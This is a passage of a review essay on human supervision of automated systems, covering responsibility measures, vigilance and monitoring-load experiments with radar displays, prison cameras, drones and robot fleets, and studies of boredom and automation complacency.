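In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), eight tutors reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. They remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers had improved the software. They had some reason for doubt, because their feedback went into an update of the assistant only once during the three-month study. Showing overseers the results of their work will reassure them only if that work has an effect.

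### When someone else will catch the error

Many systems have several people checking the same thing. Psychologists have a simple formula for how responsible one of them is for an outcome, which Douer and Meyer describe:

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make this person's action decisive. For example, two colleagues may have already caught an error that any one person could have stopped. A third person's check would matter only if both colleagues had missed the error, so N is 2 and the third person's responsibility is one third.

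That formula applies to a known past event, but an overseer deciding whether to pay attention has to consider future errors. If two colleagues each catch 80 percent of errors independently, both miss an error only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time, so a third check rarely changes anything. But if both relax for the same reason and each catches only 20 percent, they both miss 64 percent. The overseer's attention therefore makes little difference while the colleagues are attentive, but it does matter if they reason the same way as the overseer and relax too.

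The collective effort model, which the psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams published in 1993, extends expectancy theory to groups. In the model, people are motivated only if they expect their effort to improve their own performance, their performance to improve the group's, and the group's performance to lead to something they value. These three factors are multiplied, as in Vroom's formula, so if any one is zero, motivation is zero. Karau and Williams also pooled 78 studies and found that people generally try less hard in groups than alone. The size of the drop depended strongly on whether anyone could evaluate their individual work and on how well they expected their colleagues to perform.

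### How much a person adds to a better machine

Douer and Meyer's own measure is for a person who decides with the help of a machine. They define the person's causal responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the final action and Y is the machine's classification. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is how uncertain the final action is beforehand, and H(Z | Y) is how uncertain it still is once the machine's classification is known. An operator who always does what the machine recommends scores 0, and one whose actions have nothing to do with the recommendation scores 1.

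They calculated this for a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while a person decides whether to fire. They assumed that the person knows how good the machine is, has some separate information, and combines the two perfectly. When the machine's sensitivity (d′) was more than twice the person's, the person's responsibility fell below 20 percent. When it was more than three times the person's, responsibility was close to zero. Whether the person was in the loop or on the loop made no difference, but the model leaves out time, which is often the difference between the two in practice.

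A person's responsibility stayed higher when they and the designers weighed mistakes very differently. Even when the machine was three times as sensitive as the person, responsibility rose to between 40 and 50 percent if the person's and the designers' criteria for firing differed more than tenfold. Someone who cares much more than the designers did about not killing civilians can therefore still contribute.

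Oversight can still be useful when the score is low, because the score measures how far a person's choices depart from the machine's, regardless of whether the departures are correct. Suppose a machine recommends action half the time and is wrong in 1 percent of cases, whether or not it recommends action. An operator who reverses exactly those mistakes makes every final decision correct but has a responsibility of only 8 percent, while one who ignores the machine and flips a coin scores 100 percent.

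In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students, who judged the length of rectangles to decide whether factory items were defective. Half had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Everyone did 100 trials with a weak aid and 100 with a strong one.

| Student's sensitivity (d′) | Aid's sensitivity (d′) | Responsibility predicted | Responsibility measured |
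|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The students relied more on the strong aid than on the weak one, but those with the hard task still relied on it far less than they should have. Their combined sensitivity with the strong aid was only 2.0, so they would have done better by copying it every time. They believed they were contributing less with the strong aid, since they rated their own responsibility at 2.5 out of 7 with it and 4.3 with the weak one. Douer and Meyer attribute the result mainly to these students overestimating their own ability.

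This is closer to the excessive interference that Douer and Meyer warned about than to loss of motivation. Sterz and colleagues mention a similar risk in badly designed jobs, where people may override a system just to feel needed. The experiment was a poor test of whether people give up, though. It was short, and because every trial required an answer and 40 percent of the items were defective, a student who had lost interest couldn't stop watching and wait for something to happen.

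### Duty and high stakes

One objection to the futility argument is that people have reasons to watch besides pay. Nurses and reactor operators may watch carefully because a mistake could kill someone, or because watching is their job.

If the worker in Yin and colleagues' example also values each prevented error at V, the best effort level becomes p(R + V). A thousandfold rise in V can then make up for a thousandfold fall in the error rate, so a person might sensibly spend years watching for a fault that would destroy a city. The experiments in which the threat of a large loss prevented the vigilance decrement also suggest that stakes matter, but participants could avoid that loss by performing well. If pressing the button does nothing, V doesn't affect the best effort level, however large it is.

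Duty might still keep someone watching in that case, because a person can follow a rule without expecting it to achieve anything. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers of Bastani and Cachon's work, warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be right, but the warning comes from a model in which people respond only to incentives, and such a model can't show how strong their sense of duty is.

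Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make overseers more attentive, but overseers who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful decision stand if they fear they couldn't justify overruling the system.

### Overestimating one's own control

People may also fail to notice that they have no effect. Berberian and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt some agency over the movements of another person's hands, provided they heard the instructions beforehand. Students in Douer and Meyer's study overrated their ability even with feedback after every trial. An operator whose button does nothing but usually seems to work has much less information than those students had.

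I find this the most serious problem for the argument as a prediction about behaviour, since people who never discover that their work is futile have no reason to give up because of it. The hospital would still have a problem, because its alert operator would be pressing a button that does nothing. The same difficulty in judging one's own effect can also lead an overseer who never sees the results to give up on a job that matters.

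### Adding systems need not make watching less worthwhile

In the earlier example, the operator prevents as many accidents per hour of watching with twenty robots as with three, and three times as many as with one, even though the share of failures caught falls as 3/N. Adding robots therefore doesn't make the operator's work more futile in that example.

If people put in effort according to the difference it makes, as the expected value of control theory proposes, then adding robots gives this operator no reason to stop paying attention. But an operator who aims to keep all twenty robots safe will see seventeen accidents for every three prevented, and may feel that the job is hopeless. Whether adding robots makes the work feel futile therefore depends partly on whether operators judge their work by the accidents they prevent or the ones they miss.

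## Laboratory experiments with one display and with many

The earlier calculation about silent failures assumed an operator who looks at every robot in turn and never tires. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how people behave by giving some volunteers a few things to watch and others many. Most experiments used clocks, radar symbols or television pictures. People generally did worse with more to watch, but the results differ on whether their performance also declined faster over time.

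### One clock and three

In 1957 Harry Jerison and Ronald Wallis published a US Air Force study of people monitoring one clock or three. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) lists it with five other early experiments in which people watched several sources of signals. None of the six showed a vigilance decrement. Teichner likewise noted that performance tended to be less prone to decline in monitoring tasks with several targets than in simple ones.

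*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a 1963 paper in which Jerison reported on people monitoring three displays at once. Their performance started to fall from the first signal, whereas performance usually holds steady for the first five or ten minutes. The chapter treats this as a much larger decrement than usual, which seems to contradict the earlier finding of no decrement.

Both descriptions could be true of the same watch. Suppose people detect 80 percent of signals in the first two minutes and 40 percent after that. They average 43 percent for the first half hour and 40 percent for the second. A researcher comparing half hours would report almost no decrement, even though the detection rate halved after two minutes.

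### Six symbols or thirty-six

Adams doubted that wartime research on faint, brief radar blips applied to newer computerised systems, whose signals are clear and stay on the screen. Adams's group at the University of Illinois built a simulated air-defence display from moving film. Each symbol stood for an aircraft and normally carried the letter G. Participants had to report when a G changed to an F. The F lasted 20 seconds.

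In the main experiment on numbers, four groups of 15 people watched for three hours, with a signal every five minutes on average. Two groups had 6 symbols and two had 36. For each number of symbols, one group only reported the change, while the other also had to decide whether the aircraft was above or below the centre line and whether its number was odd or even.

People responded more slowly with 36 symbols than with 6, but the slowdown over the three hours was the same, about one second. Those who had to make the extra decision showed no significant slowdown with either number. Adams reports that people noticed virtually every signal, and that detection never fell below 96 percent in a previous experiment with 6 symbols. This is better than the "far from perfect" detection mentioned earlier.

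Adams suspected that people would lose interest in the crowded display if they had to watch it day after day. To test this, Adams had 12 people watch 36 symbols for three hours a day on nine consecutive days, and once more after a week off. Their responses slowed during most sessions but got faster from day to day until about the seventh day. They took about three times as long to respond as another 12 people who had done the same with 6 symbols, although they had six times as many symbols to watch.

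Average delays hide differences between symbols. In three of the group's studies, people took longer to notice a change in a symbol that stood apart from a cluster of others, and in one of them this extra delay grew as the session went on. People seem to have kept their eyes on the cluster because most of the signals came from there. An operator watching a map of the hospital would likewise be late to notice the failure of a robot alone in a distant corridor.

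A further experiment kept the number of displays at three and changed only how predictable the signals were. People who couldn't tell which display would be next were distinctly slower than those who could, even when the signals came at regular intervals. Much of the delay from extra displays may therefore come from having to search them. An operator who knew which robots were likely to fail would avoid some of that delay.

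Adams concluded that the vigilance decrement posed no serious threat to most systems of this kind, and called the human operator "a surprisingly good monitor". The first conclusion follows from the data for watches of up to three hours with clear, lasting signals. The description of the operator is too generous for jobs in which a few seconds matter, because tripling the delay could easily keep the operator from stopping a robot before it hits the glass.

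### When the longest delays grow

Howell, Johnston and Goldstein got a very different result in 1966. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977) describes their study. People watched an eight-by-eight grid for 100 minutes and pressed a button whenever a symbol appeared or vanished. The grid held 4, 8, 16 or 32 symbols, and 36 or 90 changes occurred each hour. With 32 symbols and 36 changes an hour, the average delay rose from 8 seconds to 22. No other combination produced nearly as large an increase.

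In that condition, people's quickest responses stayed as quick as at the start, while their slowest went from 24 seconds to 46. General tiredness would probably have slowed the quick responses too. The pattern better fits occasional lapses of attention when a symbol changed, which became more frequent but left most responses as quick as before.

Thackray and colleagues at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know which result would apply to air traffic controllers once computers did most of the controlling. They paid 48 male students to sit at a mock radar console for two hours. Each student saw 4, 8 or 16 aircraft, with 16 students in each group. A block of letters and digits beside each aircraft showed its identity, altitude and speed, and the display updated every six seconds as a radar sweep went round.

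The signal was an altitude of 999, which the researchers described as a malfunction that the computer had failed to detect. It appeared ten times every half hour, each time on a random aircraft, and disappeared after a minute if nobody reported it. Students pressed a button as soon as they noticed it and then touched the aircraft with a light pen. The researchers gave them three minutes of practice and took away their watches.

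The students missed one of 1,920 signals. The average delay was 2.5 seconds with 4 aircraft, 3.7 with 8 and 7.6 with 16. The difference between 4 and 8 was not statistically significant, but the students with 16 were clearly slower than both other groups. They were also the only group that slowed down significantly during the session. Their longest delay averaged 17 seconds in the first half hour and 23 in the last.

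Simple scanning could explain most of the differences between the groups. Someone who looked at each aircraft for one second, in a fixed order, would notice the signal after an average of about 1 second with 4 aircraft, 3 seconds with 8 and 7 seconds with 16. The students' delays were only slightly longer, and they included the time needed to press the button. But scanning can't explain why the longest delays grew during the session, since the number of aircraft stayed the same.

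Thackray and colleagues attributed that growth to lapses of attention, as in the 1966 study. The evidence for this is a little weak, because the test statistic for the trend in the longest delays (4.64, significant) was close to the one for the shortest (3.73, not significant). Recordings of eye movements gave some support. Six students monitoring 16 aircraft closed their eyes at least once while a signal was waiting, as did four monitoring 8 aircraft and two monitoring 4. The closures averaged only 2.4 seconds, so they could be signs of drowsiness but could not by themselves cause a 20-second delay.

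The three groups did not differ on any other measure. Heart rate and skin conductance fell equally in all three, and everyone reported becoming more bored and less attentive. At the end, students still rated themselves as reasonably attentive and only slightly bored. A supervisor could not have identified the group whose attention was slipping by asking the students how they were doing.

The detection rate of 1,919 signals out of 1,920 would also have been lower with a shorter deadline. A typical student with 16 aircraft took about 17 seconds or more to catch at least one of the ten signals in each half hour. If every 999 had been a robot ten seconds away from the glass, that student would have been too late for at least one robot in ten, even at the start of the watch.

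### Signals per operator and signals per display

All three research groups gave everyone the same number of signals, however many symbols they were watching. Each symbol therefore produced fewer signals in the crowded displays:

| Experiment | Symbols | Signals per hour | Signals per symbol per hour | Change in delay during the watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 6 | 12 | 2.0 | up about 1 s |
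| Adams | 36 | 12 | 0.3 | up about 1 s |
| Howell and colleagues | 32 | 36 | 1.1 | up 14 s |
| Thackray and colleagues | 4 | 20 | 5.0 | no significant change |
| Thackray and colleagues | 8 | 20 | 2.5 | no significant change |
| Thackray and colleagues | 16 | 20 | 1.3 | significant rise |

People are more likely to miss targets that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated luggage for targets. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the bags contained one, 16 percent when one bag in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. This is probably because people who seldom find anything become quicker to decide that a bag is clear.

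The same thing may happen on a radar screen. With 4 aircraft, each showed the signal five times an hour, and with 16, each showed it little more than once an hour. Students with 16 aircraft may have lapsed because they had more to look at, or because they so rarely found a signal when they looked at any one aircraft. When the 1966 researchers roughly doubled the number of signals, the decline on crowded displays disappeared, which supports the second explanation.

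No experiment can add displays while keeping both the total signal rate and the rate per display constant, because the total rate is the number of displays multiplied by the average rate per display. If researchers keep the rate per display constant, people with more displays get more signals overall, which tends to keep them alert.

Robot fleets work that way, since twenty robots fail four times as often as five. The laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate how much faster attention would fade with a larger fleet. But their signals were far more frequent than real failures. The FAA students had a signal every three minutes, about a thousand times as often as the operator in the earlier example, who would have one failure every 50 hours with twenty robots.

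Extra displays also bring more harmless events to check, and these can hurt detection even when people don't have to search. In *Variation in performance on auditory and visual monitoring tasks*, Loeb and Binford had people watch a single spot of light jump around a circle and report the occasional double jump. When the light jumped more often, people detected a smaller share of the double jumps. The researchers found the same with sounds, which required no looking.

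Loeb and Binford cite another experiment by Johnston, Howell and Goldstein, in which the number of symbols affected detection only when signals were rare, and the signal rate affected it only when there were many symbols. Real fleets have many robots and few failures, so they match the worst combination. However, Adams tested a more extreme version of this combination than anyone else in the table, with 36 symbols and only 12 signals an hour, and found almost no decline.

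Thackray and colleagues had no ready explanation for this. Practice could be part of the reason. Adams's participants had a practice session the day before, whereas the FAA students had three minutes, and people monitoring 36 symbols kept improving for about a week. Howell's task also relied on memory, because people could notice that a symbol had vanished only if they remembered it was there. Adams's signals disappeared after 20 seconds, so that experiment could not record the very long delays that grew in the other two experiments. Such delays would have counted as missed signals, though, and there were hardly any.

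### Prison cameras

Television pictures take longer to check than radar symbols, which are small and mostly fit into one or two glances. In 1973 Tickner and Poulton had people look for suspicious events in pictures from prison cameras (summarised in Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, *Looking for trouble*, 2013). People detected 83 percent of the events with 4 pictures, 84 percent with 9 and 64 percent with 16.

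Increasing the number of pictures from 4 to 9 did not lower the detection rate, but increasing it from 9 to 16 lowered it by 20 percentage points. The rule from the hospital example gives the same pattern. If people can fully cover about 12 pictures and recognise 84 percent of the events they look at, they should detect 84 percent of events with 4 or 9 pictures and 63 percent (12/16 of 84) with 16. Three results can't establish the limit of 12, and it would change with the length of the events and how much else was moving.

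The percentages alone don't indicate how many events each picture showed, so low prevalence may have contributed to the drop. The number of pictures was also not the only problem, since people missed about one event in six with just four, and showing fewer might not have helped.

Guidelines for camera control rooms use similar numbers. Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012), in *Human Factors of CCTV*, found that most of the literature recommended at most 16 pictures per operator, and one influential set of guidelines reduced this to 9 when there was a lot of movement. They were disappointed with the evidence, most of which concerned old analogue equipment. In one trial they describe, ten traffic operators had to spot objects on the hard shoulder of a motorway. The operators were more reliable but somewhat slower when they saw one picture at a time than when they saw four together. Showing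 pictures one by one guarantees that the operator looks at each, but an object may have been lying in the road for a while before its picture comes up.

Actual control rooms have far exceeded these limits. Stainer and colleagues cite a survey of 11 British control rooms where each operator was responsible for 27 to 520 cameras. In another survey, half the operators said they were comfortable watching up to four screens at once.

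### Volunteers and artificial signals

Using students as participants may distort these results less than using signals that participants know in advance. Näsholm and colleagues compared 84 soldiers who monitored security cameras as part of their duties with 87 civilians who had never done so. Everyone watched footage of an alleyway on one screen and described any suspicious behaviour aloud. While a group of people argued, dealt drugs and stole a bicycle, a woman walked into view behind them. In one version she put down a suspicious parcel, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder.

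Of the people shown the parcel, 55 percent failed to notice it, and 79 percent of those shown the pirate missed it. The soldiers' experience did not prevent such misses. But when the researchers told 20 other people beforehand what to look for, all of them saw it. Like those 20, participants in the radar experiments knew what to look for, because they had been given the exact letter or number. A hospital operator doesn't know what the next failure will look like, so they could miss it even with only one robot on the screen.

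Thackray and Touchstone acknowledged this limit in a later FAA report, noting that operational monitoring usually takes more than detecting a simple change. The operator must often weigh several features and judge what they mean. That takes longer than reading 999, so one person can cover fewer systems. The radar experiments therefore probably make large fleets look easier to supervise than they are.

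Short experiments are also weak evidence about people who do the job for years. Adams's ten sessions were unusual, and Teichner complained that most vigilance studies gave people very little practice and then tested them only once or twice. More practice could make operators faster, as it did with 36 symbols, but Teichner suspected from personal experience as a participant that each further session also made people less willing to try.

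People with years of practice may not attempt what the experiments asked of volunteers. Stainer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two police camera operators in Dundee for 15 minutes during each of three shifts. The control room had a wall of 47 monitors showing around 100 cameras, but both operators spent over 90 percent of their time looking at a single desk monitor on which they could call up any camera. They chose different cameras at different times of day, checking nightclubs closely at night and hardly at all in the morning. A study of two people can't show how common this is or how much crime the operators missed. But these operators dealt with having too many pictures by guessing where trouble would start, and people have no basis for guessing in an experiment where a signal is equally likely to appear anywhere.

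## Simulator experiments with one operator and several vehicles or weapons

People in the clock and radar experiments mostly had to notice a change and press a button. Simulator tasks are closer to the hospital operator's job, because people also have to work out what is wrong, and they often share the work with software that plans routes, recommends targets or monitors the gauges. Most of the experiments that varied the number of vehicles lasted minutes, and in most of the experiments that lasted hours, everyone had four vehicles.

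### Four robots or nine

*On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, by Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, tests the numbers claim most directly. In the experiment, 39 people watched recorded video from robots driving around a building. About half watched four robots and the rest watched nine. A faulty robot stopped, drove in circles on the spot, or turned from side to side without moving forward. To report a fault, the person selected the robot and pressed a button, which also fixed it.

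Most people with four robots reported over 70 percent of the faults. People with nine robots reported a smaller share and had longer response times. The two measures overlap because the researchers counted the whole duration of a missed fault as its response time, so missing more faults also raised a person's measured response time.

Each robot was faulty about 30 percent of the time, and a fault lasted 30 seconds on average. At that rate, a two-minute run would contain about five faults with four robots and eleven with nine. People with nine robots therefore had both more pictures to check and more faults to report, and the experiment can't show which hurt their performance more. In real fleets, too, each added robot brings its own failures.

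This design also avoids a weakness of the radar experiments, in which each symbol changed less often when the display was crowded. Each robot failed equally often in both groups, so the rarity of failures can't explain why people with nine robots did worse.

The experiment shows only how well people divided their attention. Each person did three two-minute runs with a one-minute break between them, which was too little time for a vigilance decrement or boredom. Faults were also common enough that, if nobody had reported any, two or three of the nine robots would have been faulty at a typical moment.

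In two of the three runs, the researchers interrupted people every 15 to 40 seconds, either with questions about a possibly faulty robot or with a short message to retype. The interruptions, especially the retyping, made the work feel harder but didn't significantly affect performance. However, if a fault began during an interruption, the researchers started timing the response only when the person came back. The measured times therefore leave out the delay during the interruption, when a faulty robot in a hospital would keep driving towards the glass.

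### Limits of three, twelve and fifteen

In another simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. They had 8, 12 or 16 missiles, which flew themselves. With 16, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. The results also supported the 70 percent limit on busy time mentioned earlier. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a similar drop in performance between 10 or 11 aircraft and 17.

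*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of studies in which experienced drone operators reached their limit at about the same number. Five Israeli reservists checked whether drones were working properly and on course. At first they saw one drone at a time and compared its readings with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone. With five drones, they found the work exhausting in less than an hour and couldn't imagine managing a sixth.

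The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and marked any abnormal readings. Operators now noticed most faults in about five seconds, and were as quick with ten drones as with five. In later versions the researchers kept adding drones until there were twenty. Operators reported feeling that they were losing control when the seventeenth arrived, and Porat and colleagues concluded that one experienced operator could supervise up to fifteen.

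When the display also showed graphs of how each reading had changed, operators found the cause of a fault in less than five minutes in nearly all cases, down from an average of 13. But they then spent more of their time investigating causes, and the number of drones they could supervise fell to ten.

The display therefore mattered far more than whether there were five drones or ten. Practice may have contributed, because the same five people tested every version, at least a month apart. The five-second delay applies only to faults that software can recognise and mark. For example, a robot that misclassifies a glass partition as open corridor would still appear to be working normally.

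The limit was much lower when operators had to watch video. In one study, ten operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, with eight events in four minutes. Seven of the ten gave up before the end, and the other three had only some success. In a later study with four drones, some operators ignored one or more of the video feeds, much as the opportunity-cost model would predict.

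Adding a drone can also make a job easier. The same ten operators followed a moving car through a city, once with one drone and once with two, the second of which automatically positioned itself to match the first. They kept the car locked in view 42 percent of the time with two drones, compared with 31 percent with one. The second drone gave them another view of the car without adding duties, and many operators used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up.

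The similar limits for missiles, drones and aircraft, about 12 to 15, are probably a coincidence rather than a general limit on how many things one person can supervise. In Porat and colleagues' work alone, the limit ranged from three to 15, depending on what operators had to do and what the screen showed them. Fan-out also depends on the task and the display.

The limit may also be hard to find with few participants. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, had five military helicopter pilots give tasks to as many as seven simulated drones. The pilots were occasionally told to look at a particular drone, and cameras recorded how long their eyes took to find it. The median was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four and 0.67 with seven. None of the differences was statistically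 significant.

Shillig and colleagues concluded that pilots can keep track of fewer drones than the five to seven the researchers had expected. They based this mainly on pilots being slower with three drones than with two. The conclusion seems too strong, because the pilots were nearly as fast with four drones as with two. The number of drones also rose during the session, so the pilots had the most practice when they had the most drones, which could hide a real effect of adding drones.

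### Sudden changes and harder vehicles

In all these comparisons, the number of vehicles stayed the same during a run or rose gradually. In a real control room it may jump, for instance when a colleague takes a break and hands over eight robots.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied changes in swarm size with 34 people recruited online. Each person watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying across a map. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and the person had to say which of four colours it had been, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

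When the number of drones rose or fell by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When the number jumped by eight or more, people did worse than when the previous clip had already shown the larger number. They did slightly better after a drop of eight or more. An operator who suddenly takes over eight more robots may therefore miss more at first than one who has had them all along. These results are tentative because the two studies had 16 and 18 people and Hunt and colleagues reported no significance tests.

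People's effort ratings followed a different pattern. After a small decrease, a clip tended to feel as hard as one with no change, or harder, as if some of the earlier strain remained. After a small increase, it felt no harder, and sometimes easier. With larger changes, these differences faded and the effect on accuracy appeared. A manager who asked operators how they were coping would therefore have missed the change that affected their performance. Ratings were just as uninformative in the FAA's radar experiment.

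One vehicle can also be harder to supervise than another. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored either one self-driving car or one drone in each trial. After about ten seconds, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles approached from different directions. The participants then reported what they had perceived and rated their workload and awareness of the situation.

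Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. Other drones could approach from above or below, and from 14 positions instead of 8. Participants reported giving the drone more attention, but evidently not enough to make up for the greater demands. These ratings may be inaccurate, because people can misjudge what they have missed. A tone also told participants when to look, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed the danger without it.

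The study can't show what happens when one person supervises a car and a drone at once, but it does suggest that counting vehicles is a crude way to measure a supervisor's load. Replacing a ground robot with a drone could leave less attention for the rest of the fleet, even though the number of vehicles stays the same.

### Two hours with four drones

The decline that short experiments can't detect appeared in a simulation at the University of Central Florida, where 131 students each supervised four drones for two hours. The students had to respond to something about twice a minute. Their two most important tasks were checking the software's count of green diamonds on a map and deciding whether to approve its choice of tanks to attack. Enemy tanks differed only slightly from friendly ones. The software's recommendations were right 60 percent of the time for about half the students and 87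 percent for the others.

Judgements about tanks became less accurate, particularly in the group with the less reliable software. That group's accuracy was fairly stable for the first 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. Performance on the counting task declined less, with most of the dips in the first hour. After the first 45 minutes, students in both groups also let more images expire unopened.

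This differs from the usual vigilance decrement, most of which occurs in the first half hour. The variety of tasks may have delayed the decline. Some of the ups and downs may also have come from differences between the images. Each quarter of an hour contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so one or two difficult ones could noticeably lower the average.

The late recovery suggests that motivation was part of the problem. The students hadn't rested, but they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. The researchers proposed that mental resources had slowly run down and that a final effort made up for the shortage. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that the students had been trying less hard and started trying again when they saw the end was near.

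Students also accepted fewer of the software's recommendations about tanks as time went on, even when the software was usually right. The researchers had expected tired people to let the software decide. They suggested that evaluating its recommendations had become one more chore, so students increasingly ignored them. A tired supervisor may therefore make more mistakes both by ignoring good advice and by approving bad advice.

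Everyone had four drones, so the simulation can't show whether having two or eight would have changed the size of the decline. But it shows that people can get worse at a job they don't find demanding, since average workload ratings were only 40 out of 100 with the less reliable software and 32 with the more reliable one.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, gave participants at MIT little to do during a four-hour mission. Each participant supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, followed them and destroyed hostile ones. One target became available each hour, and the software prompted participants for a decision about its plans every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart tested 39 people and got complete data from 30.

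Participants worked in groups of three in a mock control room, each on a separate mission. They had snacks, magazines and a second screen with internet access. Hart recorded them on video and classified what they were doing. On average, they gave the mission their full attention for 34 percent of the time, and for another 22 percent they watched it while doing something else. For the remaining 44 percent, or about an hour and three quarters, they gave it no attention. One person slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention fell in the second hour and again in the third, then levelled off.

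The required work took up about 2 percent of the mission, or less than five minutes, but participants worked for about 11 percent of it, mostly on searches and changes of plan that nobody had asked for. They worked about as much whether the software prompted them every 10 minutes or every 30, which suggests they were creating work to relieve boredom.

People who were more active found and destroyed targets sooner, but they were worse at keeping track of targets already found, because their changes interrupted software that did this well when left alone. This resembles the excessive interference that Douer and Meyer feared, although boredom seems a more likely cause here than a wish to feel useful.

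People who paid more attention tended to perform better, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and only marginally significant. The winner gave the mission her full attention 75 percent of the time, but the man who came second argued about politics with another participant for two hours, turning back to his mission about 42 times an hour. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), the published account of the experiment, reports that he scored only 1 percent below the winner and that four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time.

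Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. That is true of this mission, where noticing a new target a minute late mattered little. Forty-two glances an hour is one every 86 seconds. The operator in the earlier hospital example had ten seconds to stop a robot, so someone who checked at that rate would miss most failures.

Evidence on how performance changed as attention faded is limited. Cummings and colleagues report that reaction times to system-generated events generally decreased over the four hours, so people seem to have responded faster even while they were less attentive. But the system signaled some of these events with a tone or a blinking button, which a silent failure would not have. Four targets are also too few to show whether people got worse at finding or destroying them, so the link between attention and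 mission success comes from comparing different people. Those who watched more closely may also have been more skilled or more determined to win the prize, a $250 gift card.

In a later experiment with the same simulator, described in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students supervise four vehicles in two four-hour sessions, with six targets in each session. The students were distracted 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Hart's study. This may be partly because they scored below average on a test of how easily people get bored. Alerts in one of the sessions made no difference to their overall attention.

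Even these students paid less attention in their second session. Several told Mkrtchyan and colleagues that they now knew the system better and didn't need to watch as much to feel sure the mission was going well. They may have been right, since most performed well. But if a system rarely fails, an operator who reasons this way will get little warning when watching less becomes a mistake.

### Complacency when there is other work

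An operator with several vehicles usually works on some while software controls the others. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how this affects monitoring, although its participants had only one simulated aircraft. Forty people did four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

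The automatic system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some people, while for others it alternated every ten minutes between catching a small share and a large one. After about 20 minutes, people whose system was consistent were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When people only had to monitor the system, they noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable it was.

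People in the main experiment seem to have moved their attention to the work that needed it once the automatic system had become predictable. Boredom is a poor explanation, because the people with the least to do performed best. Being too busy can't fully explain the results either, since everyone in the main experiment had the same manual tasks. An operator who has to give routine instructions to some robots could likewise shift attention away from others that have run smoothly all morning.

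The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

### Telling overload from boredom

To separate overload from boredom, researchers have to give people too little to do, too much, and something in between, and measure the same kind of failure each time. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) comes closest to this design. In a flight simulator, one group steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines. Another group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. The automation failed only once in a 30-minute session.

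More people caught the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both in the group with all three tasks and in the group with the simple one. The people who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. Attention thus faded in people who had a lot to do or very little, but not in those with one fairly complex job. This fits the recent finding, described earlier, that performance held steady under moderate mental load and declined when the load was higher or lower.

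The comparison is imperfect because the simple task differed from engine monitoring in more than difficulty. Still, it suggests that adding vehicles could help an operator with a very dull job and harm one who is already busy. It also shows that people's monitoring can get worse within half an hour even when there is only one failure to find. A single failure is much closer to real work than a robot that is faulty 30 percent of the time.

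Porat and colleagues also saw both conditions when they compared one operator with a team. Two operators sharing two drones described the mission as "calm up to a degree of being boring", while a single operator with both drones found it challenging but not overwhelming. The pair and the single operator each missed about 2 percent of the vehicles leaving a building, so halving the staff did no measurable harm. With three drones, the single operator missed 3 percent even with extra software tools, while a team of three missed 1 percent. Teams often reported the same vehicle twice, and teams of three did so in 25 percent of cases.

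Hart compared the four-hour missions with an earlier ten-minute experiment on the same simulator, in which people had ten targets and much faster vehicles. People in the long missions did better in some respects and worse in others. The missions differed in both length and how much there was to do, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of boredom.

The table shows what each of the main experiments can test.

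| Task | People | Systems per person | Length | Mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting robot faults | 39 | 4 or 9 | 2 minutes per run | Overload |
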